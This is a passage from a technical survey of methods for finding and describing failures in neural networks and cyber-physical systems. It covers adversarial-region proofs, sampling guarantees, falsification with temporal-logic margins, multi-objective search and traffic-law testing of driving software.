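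Park and colleagues tested their tool, ASPIRE, on short programs. One is a hash function that returns the remainder when a·x is divided by M. A hash function should never return a negative number, but in many programming languages this remainder can be negative. ASPIRE reported that the fault can occur when M is prime, one of a and x lies between −M and 0, and the other lies between 0 and M. The condition requires M to be prime because it would otherwise include inputs such as a = 2, x = −3 and M = 6, which leave no remainder. But it misses a = 1, x = −1 and M = 4, which gives −1. ASPIRE's language for conditions could not express that M divides a·x, so the weakest condition it could express left out real failures.

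ASPIRE found best disjunctions for all 35 programs in one test set, in at most seven minutes each, although the largest language contained about 10¹³ properties. Many of the answers were trivial, because Park and colleagues had adapted the languages from ones designed for outer approximations. For a program that reverses a list, ASPIRE's answer was only that a one-element list comes out unchanged. The tool requires a bounded range for every variable and a limit on loops and recursion, and its guarantees hold only within those limits. After 20 minutes it stops and returns the properties found so far. Each of these is still weakest or strongest, but together they may not form a best description.

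### From witnesses to a proved region

*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) presents PARADE, a method for image classifiers that turns witnesses into one large box containing only violations. An adversarial example is a slightly altered image that the network misclassifies, and PARADE searches for a box of images that the network assigns to the same wrong class. That class must outscore all nine others at once, so the task has the same form as finding a joint violation.

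PARADE first runs an attack many times near the original image and fits a box around the successful results. This box usually includes some images that are not adversarial. A verifier then computes a linear lower bound on the amount by which the wrong class outscores the correct one. If the bound is positive throughout the box, every image in the box is adversarial and the method stops. Otherwise, PARADE shrinks the box until the same bound is at least −p everywhere, and runs the verifier again on the smaller box.

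Setting p to zero would produce a proved box at once, but the box would usually be too small, because the bound is loose on a large box. PARADE therefore sets p to a fixed fraction of the current shortfall. The bound tightens as the box shrinks, so areas that looked doubtful in one round can pass in the next. Once p is very small, PARADE sets it to zero to finish.

For changes in pixel values, PARADE shrinks a box by solving a linear program that keeps the sum of the side lengths as large as possible. It may fix a few pixels at single values so that the others can keep wide ranges. This method worked in 193 of 194 cases, while shrinking every side by the same amount worked in only 141.

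The sum of a box's side lengths is only a proxy for its volume. Suppose the fitted box in the example network is x₁ > 0.6, x₂ > 0.7. A lower bound on the first score is x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, which falls to −0.2 at the box's lower corner. With p at zero, any smaller box whose two lower limits add up to 1.5 is acceptable. The side lengths of each such box add up to 0.5, but the areas range from 4 to 6.25 percent of the square. Even the largest box covers only half of the joint violation set.

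On a six-layer network with about 62,000 neurons, which classifies colour photographs, the median region contained 10⁵⁷³ images and took about two minutes to find. For combinations of rotation, scaling and shearing, regions on a smaller network contained at least 10⁵⁹⁹ images and took about 23 minutes. These counts are large mainly because an image has 3,072 colour values. If each value had the same number of options, 10⁵⁷³ images would mean only about 1.5 options per value. PARADE does not estimate how much of the violation set the box covers. Dimitrov and colleagues note that verifiers do not yet scale to large photographs such as those in ImageNet.

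### Testing boxes by random sampling

A tester can avoid the verifier by accepting a small, measurable risk of error. Suppose a share p of a box consists of joint violations. The chance that n random points from the box are all joint violations is pⁿ. If p is less than a required purity R, this chance is less than Rⁿ. To keep it at or below δ, the tester needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln R

points. For a purity of 99.5 percent and a δ of 0.1 percent, n is 1,379. Neither the number of inputs nor the size of the network appears in the formula.

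This is a simple case of the statistics of tolerance limits, which Samuel Wilks worked out in 1942. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses it in a tool called ε-ProVe. Like the exact counting algorithm, ε-ProVe keeps splitting boxes that contain both safe and violating inputs, but it tests random points in each box instead of calling a verifier. It labels a box as violating if every point breaks the property and as safe if none does, and it stops splitting at a minimum size.

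The purity guarantee is that at most 0.5 percent of each returned box, by volume, has the wrong label. The confidence, here 99.9 percent, is the probability, over the random sampling, that every returned box meets this limit. Guaranteeing this for many boxes at once takes more sample points per box. About 3,250 points per box are enough for up to 10,000 boxes, and Marzari and colleagues used 3,500.

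ε-ProVe also has a coverage guarantee, but it applies under much narrower conditions. It assumes that boxes with sides at least k times the minimum length can fill the true set exactly, which is impossible for a set with a slanted edge. The tool then finds at least ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of the set, where d is the number of inputs. With k = 10 and five inputs, that is only 33 percent. The theorem also requires the smallest permitted box to fill more than a share 1 − R of the domain, or 0.5 percent here. On one network, ε-ProVe returned 335 separate boxes that together filled 78.5 percent of the domain, so many of them must have been smaller than that. The high coverage in the experiments is therefore a measurement, and the theorem does not guarantee it.

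That network was one of the two-input networks from the counting experiments. ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds on it, while the exact count took 234 minutes and put the safe share at 79.1 percent. On a similar network, an exact counter checked all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had labelled safe. Only two contained violations, which made up less than 0.05 percent of each box.

On an ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe returned 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds. They filled 97.5 percent of the domain, compared with a safe share of 99.25 percent estimated from a million random samples. This is close for mapping safe inputs, but the remaining 2.5 percent is more than three times the size of the violation set, estimated at 0.75 percent. Marzari and colleagues note that the same method can list violating boxes, but they leave testing this to future work.

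### Fewer boxes from random forests

ε-ProVe makes all its cuts in a single tree, which tends to break the set into many small pieces. RF-ProVe, the method in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, grows many shallow trees instead. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains each tree on a different random selection of them. Each tree divides the domain into boxes with at most five cuts in a row. RF-ProVe collects every box that contains only members of the target set, from all the trees.

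Some of these boxes look pure only because few training points landed in them. If a box has fewer than 1,379 training points, RF-ProVe draws 1,379 new points from it and drops the box if any of them is outside the set. This step, called active resampling, reduced the share of the returned volume that was wrong on Dubins rejoin from 3.4 to 0.3 percent, and the number of boxes from 308 to 136. On the simpler cart-pole task, it reduced the error only from 0.39 to 0.3 percent.

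The table compares RF-ProVe with the other methods on three tasks. The exact method could handle only one of them, VCAS. "Error" is the share of the returned volume that lies outside the true set.

| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
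| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| Lunar lander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| Lunar lander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On Dubins rejoin, ε-ProVe ran into memory problems before it reached the 90 percent target. RF-ProVe reached it with 136 boxes, which take 2,176 numbers to write down. That is far fewer than PREMAP's 48,000, but still a lot to read.

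RF-ProVe's guarantees are weaker than these results suggest. The 99.9 percent confidence applies to each box separately. If RF-ProVe tests 1,024 candidate boxes, it would need about 2,760 points per box to have the same confidence in all of them together. The formula also assumes that the box is chosen before the points are drawn, but RF-ProVe runs no new test on a box that already contains 1,379 training points, even though it selected the box because those points were pure. Finally, two boxes that share most of their volume may have their errors in different places, so the error of the union can exceed the 0.5 percent allowed for each box.

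The coverage theorem requires more than 10¹⁵ training points for eight inputs, trees of depth five and 1,379 points for every smallest possible box, but the experiments used 20,000. The coverage figures for RF-ProVe, like PREMAP's, are estimates from 10,000 samples.

### Confidence and proof

Critics can object that a box labelled "safe with 99 percent confidence" has no proof behind it. The errors may be concentrated in one part of the box, and an attacker will look for that part. Dimitrov and colleagues found such concentrations when they compared PARADE with a method that accepts a region if at least 90 percent of sampled images are adversarial. In the 24 regions this method accepted, an average of 95.5 percent of the images were adversarial. They then examined the corner of each region nearest the original image, with sides a tenth as long as the region's. In 14 regions, fewer than half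 of the images in that corner were adversarial, and in nine of those, none were. The regions had three dimensions, so each corner made up 0.1 percent of the volume. Even a region where 99.5 percent of the images are adversarial could contain a corner like this.

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, concede part of this objection, since tolerance limits bound how many inputs cross an estimated limit but not by how much. They also use extreme value statistics to bound the size of the error. They reply to critics that formal solvers often give no answer on hard problems, and that a bare "unsafe" verdict doesn't show how common the failures are. They used sampled limits on neurons to answer, with at least 99 percent confidence, competition problems that leading verifiers had left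 open.

Because statistical boxes come without a proof, they are much better suited to describing failures than to certifying that a system is safe. If a box of supposedly safe inputs is 0.5 percent wrong, it contains failures that nobody will look for. The same error rate in a box of supposed joint violations means that it includes some harmless inputs, which waste a little of a developer's time or make a guard intervene unnecessarily.

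A tester can also use sampling to find the boxes and a verifier to prove them. Marzari and colleagues did this for two networks on which ε-ProVe had labelled the whole domain safe, and the verifier VeriNet confirmed both results. Proving a box of joint violations is easier than searching for one, because the verifier can check separately that each requirement fails everywhere in the box. RF-ProVe's 136 boxes on Dubins rejoin would need 816 checks, each of a single inequality on a small part of the domain. The tester could shrink any box that failed a check, as PARADE does. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also starts from samples, which it uses to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. It then divides the input space into candidate regions with regression trees and computes a guaranteed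 range for the probability that the network is safe.

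## Searching with one combined score when only outputs can be observed

Many systems are too complicated to analyse from the inside, or their owners do not share how they work. For example, a simulated car combines an engine, a gearbox and control software, and a tester may only be able to choose the throttle and brake, run the simulation and record what happens. Searching for failures this way is called black-box search. Researchers usually count the simulations a search needs, because each one can be slow. In *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*, one run of a driving simulator took about 30 seconds.

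### Turning a requirement into a margin

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its main operators are "always" and "eventually", each with a time window, and they combine with "and", "or" and "not". Researchers often test search tools on this requirement for a car with an automatic transmission:

if always[0,30] (engine speed < 3,000), then always[0,4] (road speed < 35).

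The car must therefore stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds, unless its engine reaches 3,000 revolutions per minute at some point in the 30-second run. A few rules turn any such formula into a margin:

- A comparison has as its margin the distance from the limit, such as 35 minus the road speed.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin in its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.
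- "Not" reverses the sign.

"If P then Q" means "not P, or Q". Let R be the highest engine speed in the run and V the highest road speed in the first 4 seconds. The margin is then

max(R − 3,000, 35 − V).

If the engine peaks at 2,900 and the car reaches 36, the margin is max(−100, −1) = −1, so this run breaks the requirement.

The requirement "the engine reaches 3,000 at some point or the car stays below 35 at the start" is broken only when both parts are false. Likewise, "A or B or C" is false only when all three parts are false, and its margin is the largest of their three margins. A tester can therefore search for joint violations of any list of requirements by joining them with "or" instead of "and" in any tool that accepts the full logic. The tool then tries to push the largest margin below zero.

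The search also needs the input as a short list of numbers. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) represent a 50-second drive as seven throttle levels and three brake levels at evenly spaced times, joined by smooth curves. Their example requires the car's speed to stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the speed peaks at about 119.6 in that time, a margin of 0.42. With full throttle throughout, the margin is −0.21.

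### How one margin hides the others

Many tools search with CMA-ES, an algorithm that draws a group of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the best ones, and moves and reshapes the distribution to fit them. It works well only if the score ranks the candidates sensibly, which a combined score may not do when the margins have different units.

Sato and colleagues show this with a transmission example. They look for an input that keeps the engine speed at or below 2,400 and the car's speed at or below 60 while the gearbox reaches third gear. An input that meets all three conditions violates the three opposite requirements at once. The table gives the margins for the conditions, so the goal of the search is to make the smallest margin positive.

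| Candidate | Engine speed | Road speed | Gear | Smallest margin | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,400 | 59.9 | −2 | −2 | 7 |
| B | −9 | 2 | 1 | −9 | 5 |
| C | −180 | 2 | −1 | −180 | 8 |

Candidate A has the highest combined score, −2, but it is the drive with the brake fully pressed and no throttle. Candidate B uses moderate throttle, reaches third gear and exceeds the engine limit by only 9 revolutions per minute, so it is almost a solution. The combined score ranks B below A because 9 revolutions per minute count for more than two gears.

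### Adding up ranks

Sato and colleagues' remedy is to compare positions in the group instead of margins. They adapted a method called multiple constraint ranking, which other researchers had developed for engineering design. The tester picks one condition as the objective and treats the others as constraints. Each candidate then receives several ranks, with 1 as the best:

- one rank for each constraint, according to how badly the candidate breaks it, with all candidates that meet it tied for first;
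- one rank for the number of constraints it breaks;
- one rank for the objective, which counts only if some candidate in the group meets every constraint.

The lowest total is best. With engine speed as the objective, B ranks second on engine speed and first on everything else, for a total of 5. A ranks first on engine speed and road speed, third on gear and joint second on the number of broken constraints, for a total of 7. Changing the units would not change these ranks.

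The table shows how many of 20 runs found a solution within ten minutes. Both methods used the same implementation of CMA-ES. Sato and colleagues tried each condition as the objective and reported the best and worst choices.

| Task | Smallest margin | Ranks, best objective | Ranks, worst objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission, engine limit 2,500 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Transmission, engine limit 2,400 | 7 | 19 | 6 |
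| Transmission, engine limit 2,300 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Fuel control | 7 | 14 | 10 |
| Wind turbine | 16 | 20 | 19 |

On the hardest task, ranking succeeded in 9 runs and the combined score in none. Failed runs with the combined score tended to end before time ran out because the score had stopped improving. On another task, where both conditions concerned road speed and the scale problem mattered less, ranking succeeded in 15 runs and the combined score in 16.

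The 9 successes depended on choosing engine speed as the objective. With gear as the objective, ranking also failed in all 20 runs. The three candidates above suggest why. If gear is the objective, the stationary car (A) gains a place for breaking no constraints, and the drive that has almost succeeded (B) loses one for slightly exceeding the engine limit. Both then total 6, so they rank equally.

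Sato and colleagues recommend choosing the condition that looks hardest to meet. A tester who cannot tell which condition is hardest may have to run the search once for each.

### Rescaling, separate models and bandits

A simpler remedy is to divide each margin by the range of its quantity. In Sato and colleagues' example, engine speed runs from 0 to 5,000, road speed from 0 to 100 and gear from 1 to 3. The smallest margins of A, B and C become −1, −0.002 and −0.5, which puts B first. Rescaling works equally well whether the search is for one broken requirement or a joint violation, because it changes only the margins, and the tester can still take the smallest or the largest.

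The combined score can still leave the search without guidance. The gear margin takes only a few values, so every drive that peaks in second gear and exceeds the engine limit by less than 2,500 scores exactly −0.5, however well it does otherwise. Peltomäki and Porres also warn that one margin can hide another even after suitable scaling.

Other methods keep the margins separate for longer. One simulation yields all of them, so recording only the smallest or largest discards information. Mathesen, Pedrielli and Fainekos published the algorithm minBO in 2021. It starts with some random tests and fits a separate statistical model to each requirement's margin. Each model predicts the margin for untested inputs and the uncertainty of that prediction. For each requirement, minBO finds the test with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the test should reduce the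 lowest margin found so far. It runs the best of these tests, updates the models and repeats.

This search looks for one broken requirement. A test that is very likely to break A gets a high score even if it is certain to satisfy B. To find joint violations, the algorithm would have to use all the models together and estimate how far each test would lower the largest margin.

Peltomäki and Porres replace the statistical models with neural networks. For each requirement, one network predicts the margin and another, called a generator, turns random numbers into tests with low predicted margins. Training all the networks after every simulation takes a lot of computation, so the final version trains only one pair at a time. It chooses the pair with a rule inspired by the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown odds.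 After each simulation, the algorithm records which requirement had the lowest margin. The more often a requirement has had the lowest margin, the more likely the algorithm is to choose its generator next.

They tested this on three mathematical functions of three inputs, each of which had to stay above zero. With 80 evaluations per run, a single generator that received only the smallest of the three values succeeded in 16 of 50 runs. Separate generators succeeded in 39 runs without the bandit rule and 46 with it. But two of the functions never fall below 5, so only one requirement could fail. The bandit rule helped by concentrating on that requirement, an approach that would not work in a search for inputs that break several requirements at once.

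An earlier bandit method, published by Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini in 2019, looks for a limited kind of joint violation. Sato and colleagues explain that it handles requirements of the form "always (A and B)" and "always (A or B)". A run breaks the second only if A and B both fail at the same moment. The method does not cover a run in which A fails early and B fails later, which is also a joint violation when each requirement applies to the whole run.

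The same researchers' later tool, ForeSee, avoids comparing margins with different units. It uses a tree search to choose which parts of a formula to score by their margins and which to score only as true or false. ForeSee looks for an input that breaks at least one requirement if the tester joins the requirements with "and", or one that breaks all of them if the tester joins them with "or".

### How the tools compare in 2026

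The main public comparison of these tools is the falsification category of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes that year's eight entries. Each tool had ten runs per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. No tool was best overall, and the organisers did not name a winner.

Several benchmarks are labelled "conjunctive requirement", but breaking any one part solves them. Joint violations appear instead in requirements that contain "if" or "or". The table shows two benchmarks of each type and the average number of simulations in successful runs. All the tools had to use inputs that change in steps at fixed times. ConBO-LS extends minBO's approach to larger sets of requirements, and GLLMPro uses a language model to propose tests.

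| Benchmark | What an input must do | Random | ForeSee | ConBO-LS | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission, "if" | Keep the engine below 3,000 and reach 35 within 4 seconds | 156.6 | 108.2 | 304.5 | 30.7 |
| Five cars, "or" | Break two conditions on the gaps between cars | 19.6 | 14.1 | 11.4 | 3.7 |
| Transmission, "and" | Break at least one of three "if" requirements | 149.0 | 163.2 | 239.2 | 350.8 |
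| Five cars, "and" | Break at least one of four minimum gaps | 396.7 | 102.3 | 244.2 | – |

Every run in the table succeeded except four of random search's ten runs on the last benchmark. On both transmission benchmarks, random search needed fewer simulations than ConBO-LS, partly because ConBO-LS starts with 100 random tests and shares its 1,500 simulations among all of a model's requirements. Once it breaks a requirement, it drops that requirement and continues with the rest. It therefore produces a set of tests in which each requirement fails at least once, but it never tries to make the requirements fail together.

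The joint violations in the "if" and "or" benchmarks are also fairly easy to find, since random search found them in every run. These benchmarks show that the tools can handle such formulas, but they give little evidence of how well the tools would handle three or four requirements that rarely fail together.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues did not enter their tool, LLM-Falsifier, in the competition, but they ran it on 21 of the 2025 benchmarks. It also uses a language model, whose prompt includes the names of the inputs and outputs, the recorded outputs and the moment that determined the margin. The input format was different from that in the table. LLM-Falsifier needed an average of 3.3 simulations for the transmission's "if" requirement (random search needed 74.4), 1.7 for the cars' "or" requirement (random search needed 77.9) and 3.1 for the three transmission requirements joined by "and"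 (random search needed 58.8).

The names account for part of this success. On the requirement to stay at or below 120, a small model needed 25.2 simulations on average when the inputs were only numbered, and 1.4 when the prompt gave the requirement and the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed". But even without names, the same model broke a requirement for a magnet controller on its first attempt in every run, so something else must have made that attempt a good one. Random search failed to break that requirement in all ten of its runs of 1,500 simulations.

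LLM-Falsifier, using the strongest of the three language models tested, never broke two of the four requirements on gear changes within its limit of 100 simulations. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute this to the margin, which stays constant over wide stretches because gears are whole numbers. The same model took about 82 seconds per attempt on the transmission, so the tool is most useful when each simulation is slow.

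### When a search finds nothing

*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* describes falsification as sound but not complete, meaning that the failures it reports are real but it can miss others. A search that finds no failures therefore doesn't prove that the model meets its requirements, whichever score it uses.

In one competition benchmark with five cars, for example, the gap between the last two cars must regularly stay at 8 or more for five seconds. Random search did not break this requirement in ten runs of 1,500 simulations, but ForeSee broke it in eight of its ten runs with the same input format.

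The input format can determine whether a search succeeds. One transmission requirement is that the car should stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. With inputs that changed in steps every five seconds, random search broke this requirement in all ten runs, after 20.5 simulations on average. In the part of the competition where participants could choose the format, random search broke it in only one run, after 923 simulations.

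Statistical estimates do not fully solve this problem. The tool Part-X divides the input space into regions and uses the simulations to estimate what share of all inputs fail, with lower and upper bounds at 95 percent confidence. It reported both bounds as zero for the gap requirement that ForeSee broke, where it found no failure, and also for the four minimum gaps, where it found a failure in every run. The true share may be very small, but a tester who read only the bounds would conclude that no inputs fail.

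### Keeping the inputs realistic

A violation is of little use if no driver could produce it. Limits that link several inputs are harder to enforce than limits on a single input, which only require the search to stay within a fixed range. Zhang, Arcaini and Hasuo (2020), in *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification*, studied the rule that a driver should not press the throttle and brake together. A standard search found a violation of the requirement to stay below 120 in all 30 runs, but the inputs followed this rule in only one.

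They tried three ways to enforce such limits. The first, embedding, replaces the requirement with "if the input follows the rule, then the requirement holds". An input breaks this formula only if it follows the rule and breaks the original requirement. The formula's margin again combines two quantities that may have different units, so the scale problem can return.

The second method gives the rule strict priority. It scales the input's violation of the rule to a number v between 0 and 1 and the requirement's margin to a number m between 0 and 1, where v is 0 if the input follows the rule and m is 0 if it breaks the requirement. The search then minimises

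10 × ⌈9v⌉ + 9m,

where the brackets mean rounding up. An input that breaks the rule scores at least 10, and one that follows it scores at most 9. The search therefore prefers every valid input to every invalid one, and a score of 0 means that a valid input breaks the requirement. For joint violations, m could be the largest of several scaled margins. The third method uses the same priorities but skips the simulation when an input breaks the rule, which saves time but leaves the search with less information.

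The table shows how many of 30 runs found a valid violation.

| Requirement | Rule for the inputs | Embedding | Priority | Priority, fewer simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay below 120 | Throttle or brake always at 0 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Stay below 120 | Throttle at most 20 or brake at most 50 | 26 | 19 | 15 |
| Do not hold a speed of 50 to 60 for 20 seconds | One pedal's value more than three times the other's | 9 | 28 | 26 |

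No method was always best. The two priority methods had the most trouble with the strictest requirement, but allowing a little overlap between the pedals made it much easier to break.

Another option is to describe inputs in a way that makes most of them valid. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* tests a car's lane-keeping system on virtual roads, which must not cross themselves or turn too sharply. Its algorithm describes each road by a list of curvatures, because random curvatures give a valid road much more often than random points on a map. It discards any invalid road and generates another. Finding a valid road still took about 9 seconds per test for the most complicated roads, while each simulation took about 32 seconds.

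### Generating many failing tests

A developer who wants to find the cause of a failure may need many different witnesses, and a trained generator can supply them. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* explains how to train one without any existing examples of failures:

1. Run some random tests and record their margins, scaled so that the highest possible value is 1 and every violation counts as 0.
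2. Train one network to predict the margin of a test.
3. Train the generator to turn random numbers into tests with a predicted margin of 0.
4. Run one of the generator's tests in the simulator, add the result to the data and train both networks again.

This process can end up producing the same type of failure repeatedly. To avoid this, WOGAN, the algorithm in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*, trains its generator to imitate a varied collection of low-margin tests. The margin-predicting network then rejects generated tests that are unlikely to fail.

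After 1,500 simulations of training, each generator produced 1,500 new tests. On the transmission's "if" requirement, which only a joint violation can break, the generators' failing tests had an average diversity score of 451.4, compared with 4.2 for failing tests from random sampling. The score measures variety, not the number of failures, but the difference shows that the generators had learned many ways to break the requirement.

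The same approach could work for a longer list of requirements if the score were the largest scaled margin, which is 0 only when a test breaks all of them. However, a generator can learn only from tests the search has already run. WOGAN's generators produced no failing tests for the requirement to stay below 120 or for the gap requirement that random search never broke. On a fuel-control requirement, they produced at least one failing test in 42 percent of trials, compared with 90 percent for random sampling, because the filter was inaccurate for margins close to zero.

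## Searching with a separate objective for each requirement

Many evolutionary searches keep each requirement's margin separate, so that one cannot mask the others. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) defines such a search by the system under test, the input domain, several fitness functions that each score a test, and an oracle that uses the scores to decide whether the test fails. The oracle determines whether a test must break one requirement or all of them to count as a failure. But the fitness scores guide the search, so it can move away from joint violations even when the oracle counts only those as failures.

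### Comparing tests by dominance

One test Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Pareto dominance compares margins only within the same requirement, so the scale problem does not arise.

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, use the standard algorithm based on dominance, NSGA-II, which works as follows:

1. It runs a random population of tests.
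2. It creates new tests by recombining existing ones and changing some of their values, and runs those too.
3. It sorts the old and new tests into fronts (non-dominated sorting). The first front contains every test that no other test dominates. Once those are set aside, the tests that no remaining test dominates form the second front, and so on.
4. It fills the next population from the first front downwards. If only part of a front fits, it keeps the tests with the largest crowding distance, which measures how far a test is from its neighbours on the front. Tests at the ends of a front get an infinite distance, so they come first.

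Suppose a car must keep a minimum gap and stay below a speed limit, and the search tries to minimize both margins.

| Test | Gap margin (m) | Speed margin (km/h) | Front |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −3 | 8 | 1 |
| Q | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| R | 5 | −6 | 1 |
| S | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| T | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Q dominates S, and S dominates T. None of P, Q and R dominates another, because each is worse than each of the others on at least one margin. If the next population has room for only two tests, NSGA-II keeps P and R, which are at the ends of the front, and discards Q, the only joint violation. A tester can save every joint violation in a separate archive, but the search would still create its next tests from P and R.

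Dominance sometimes gives no guidance. In the one-dimensional example with margins 6 − x and x − 8, lowering one margin always raises the other, so every input from 0 to 10 is on the first front. Crowding distance then spreads the tests across the domain, so only about a fifth of them are between 6 and 8, where both requirements fail.

### Why dominance stops ranking tests

If two random tests have n independent margins that never tie, the first test is better on any one margin with probability 1/2, and on all n with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The same is true of the second, so the chance that one dominates the other is 2 × 2⁻ⁿ. This chance is 1 in 2 for two requirements, 1 in 16 for five and 1 in 512 for ten.

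With 100 random tests, an average of about 5 are on the first front when there are two requirements, and about 14 when there are three. With ten requirements, each of the other 99 tests has a 1 in 1,024 chance of dominating a given test, so on average at least 90 of the 100 are on the first front. Selection then depends almost entirely on crowding distance, which favours unusual tests whether or not they are close to breaking every requirement.

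Real margins are rarely independent. Dominance remains useful for longer when requirements tend to fail together, and becomes useless sooner when they conflict.

### One test for each requirement

Software testers ran into this problem when they treated every branch of a program as an objective. A branch is a path the program can take at a decision point, and a program may have hundreds. Annibale Panichella, Fitsum Kifetew and Paolo Tonella published a solution called MOSA in 2015. For each branch that no test has covered yet, MOSA finds the test that came closest to covering it and puts that test on the first front. When a test covers a branch, MOSA saves the test in an archive and removes the branch from the objectives.

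FITEST applies the same idea to driver-assistance features that can interfere with each other, such as automatic braking and cruise control. SAMOTA (Haq and colleagues, 2022) reduces the number of simulations. According to *On the Benefits of Semi-Supervised Test Case Generation for Simulation Models* (2023), SAMOTA trains models on the tests run so far and uses their predictions to find a promising test for each uncovered objective. It then groups the promising tests into clusters, trains a separate model on each cluster and searches there for improvements. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) considers this approach unrealistic for tests of up to 2,500 actions, because no model is likely to make accurate predictions from such long inputs.

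These algorithms build a test suite and do not look for joint violations. In the example above, P breaks the gap requirement and R breaks the speed limit, so a search like MOSA would archive both tests, drop both objectives and stop, whether or not it had found Q.

To find joint violations, the search must keep an objective active after a test has broken it. It must also record in the archive which requirements each test breaks together, and give priority to the test closest to breaking each uncovered combination instead of each uncovered requirement. The natural measure of closeness is the largest margin in the combination, but using it brings back the scale problem unless the tester rescales the margins. Seven requirements have 120 combinations of two or more, so the tester may have to choose which ones to search for.

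### Different ways to break one law

Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *LawBreaker*, use a similar archive, but their objectives are logical formulas, so a single objective can already require several failures. LawBreaker tests driving software against traffic laws. It first works out the ways in which a law can fail:

- "A and B" fails in every way that A can fail and every way that B can fail, so LawBreaker merges the two lists.
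- "A or B" fails only if both parts do, so LawBreaker pairs every way of breaking A with every way of breaking B.
- "Always A" fails if A fails at some moment.

For example, the requirement "always, if a or b holds, then c holds" can fail in two ways, either because a holds without c at some moment or because b does. Similarly, a car can break a Chinese law on yellow lights by hesitating when it is already on the stop line, or by driving on when it has room to stop.

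Joining whole laws with "or" therefore makes LawBreaker search for joint violations too. Two laws that can each fail in five ways give 25 objectives, and a test that achieves any of them breaks both laws.

For each way of breaking a law that no test has achieved yet, LawBreaker keeps the test that came closest. It uses the kept tests as parents for the next generation. Sun and colleagues applied it to two versions of Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws they tested, and 173 of the generated tests also caused accidents.

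Experiments in three traffic scenarios compared LawBreaker with random testing. The traffic laws could be broken in 82 ways. With 420 tests per run, LawBreaker found between 16 and 25 of these on average, depending on the scenario and the software version, while random testing found between 15 and 24. LawBreaker had the higher average in all six comparisons, but its lead ranged from less than one to just under five, and each setting had only four runs. Most of the benefit in these experiments therefore came from listing the ways to break the laws, since random tests also found many of them.

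### Rulebooks

Another way to compare tests on many requirements is to rank the requirements by importance. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed a format for this, called a rulebook, at the self-driving company nuTonomy (*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, 2019). Each rule measures how badly a car's behaviour violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. A rulebook ranks some rules above others and can leave other pairs unranked.

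One behaviour is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. Suppose a car meets an obstacle and has four options:

- **a:** stay in the lane and get stuck behind the obstacle;
- **b:** stay in the lane and pass too close to the obstacle;
- **c:** leave the lane and pass at a safe distance;
- **d:** do the same as c by a longer route.

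The most important rule is not to get stuck, and the least important is to take a short route. Keeping clear of the obstacle and staying in the lane rank between these, and neither outranks the other. Options b, c and d are then all better than a, and c is better than d. But b and c are incomparable, since each breaks a rule that the other keeps. If the rulebook instead ranks clearance above lane keeping, c and d become better than b.

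A rulebook with no priorities among its rules gives ordinary Pareto dominance. A complete ranking of the rules compares two behaviours on the top rule first and moves to the next rule only when they tie, so it can order any two behaviours whose scores differ, however many rules there are. But if the scores are exact measurements, two violations of the top rule will rarely tie, so the lower rules have little influence.

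### Searching for the most severe combination

Censi and colleagues designed rulebooks to help a car choose the best available behaviour, but a tester can use the same ordering to find the worst. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combines rulebooks with two existing tools, Scenic and VerifAI. Scenic is a language for describing traffic scenarios in which some details, such as the cars' speeds and positions, can vary. VerifAI chooses values for those details, runs the simulations and checks the results.

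The sampler records which rules each run breaks and deletes an old combination when it finds one that is worse under the rulebook. Recording only whether a rule is broken makes ties common, so lower-ranked rules can still influence the search. However, the sampler does not record near misses, such as a run that came within a centimetre of breaking another rule.

To choose the next test, the sampler divides the range of each input variable into equal intervals. It scores each interval by

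c + √(2 ln t / T),

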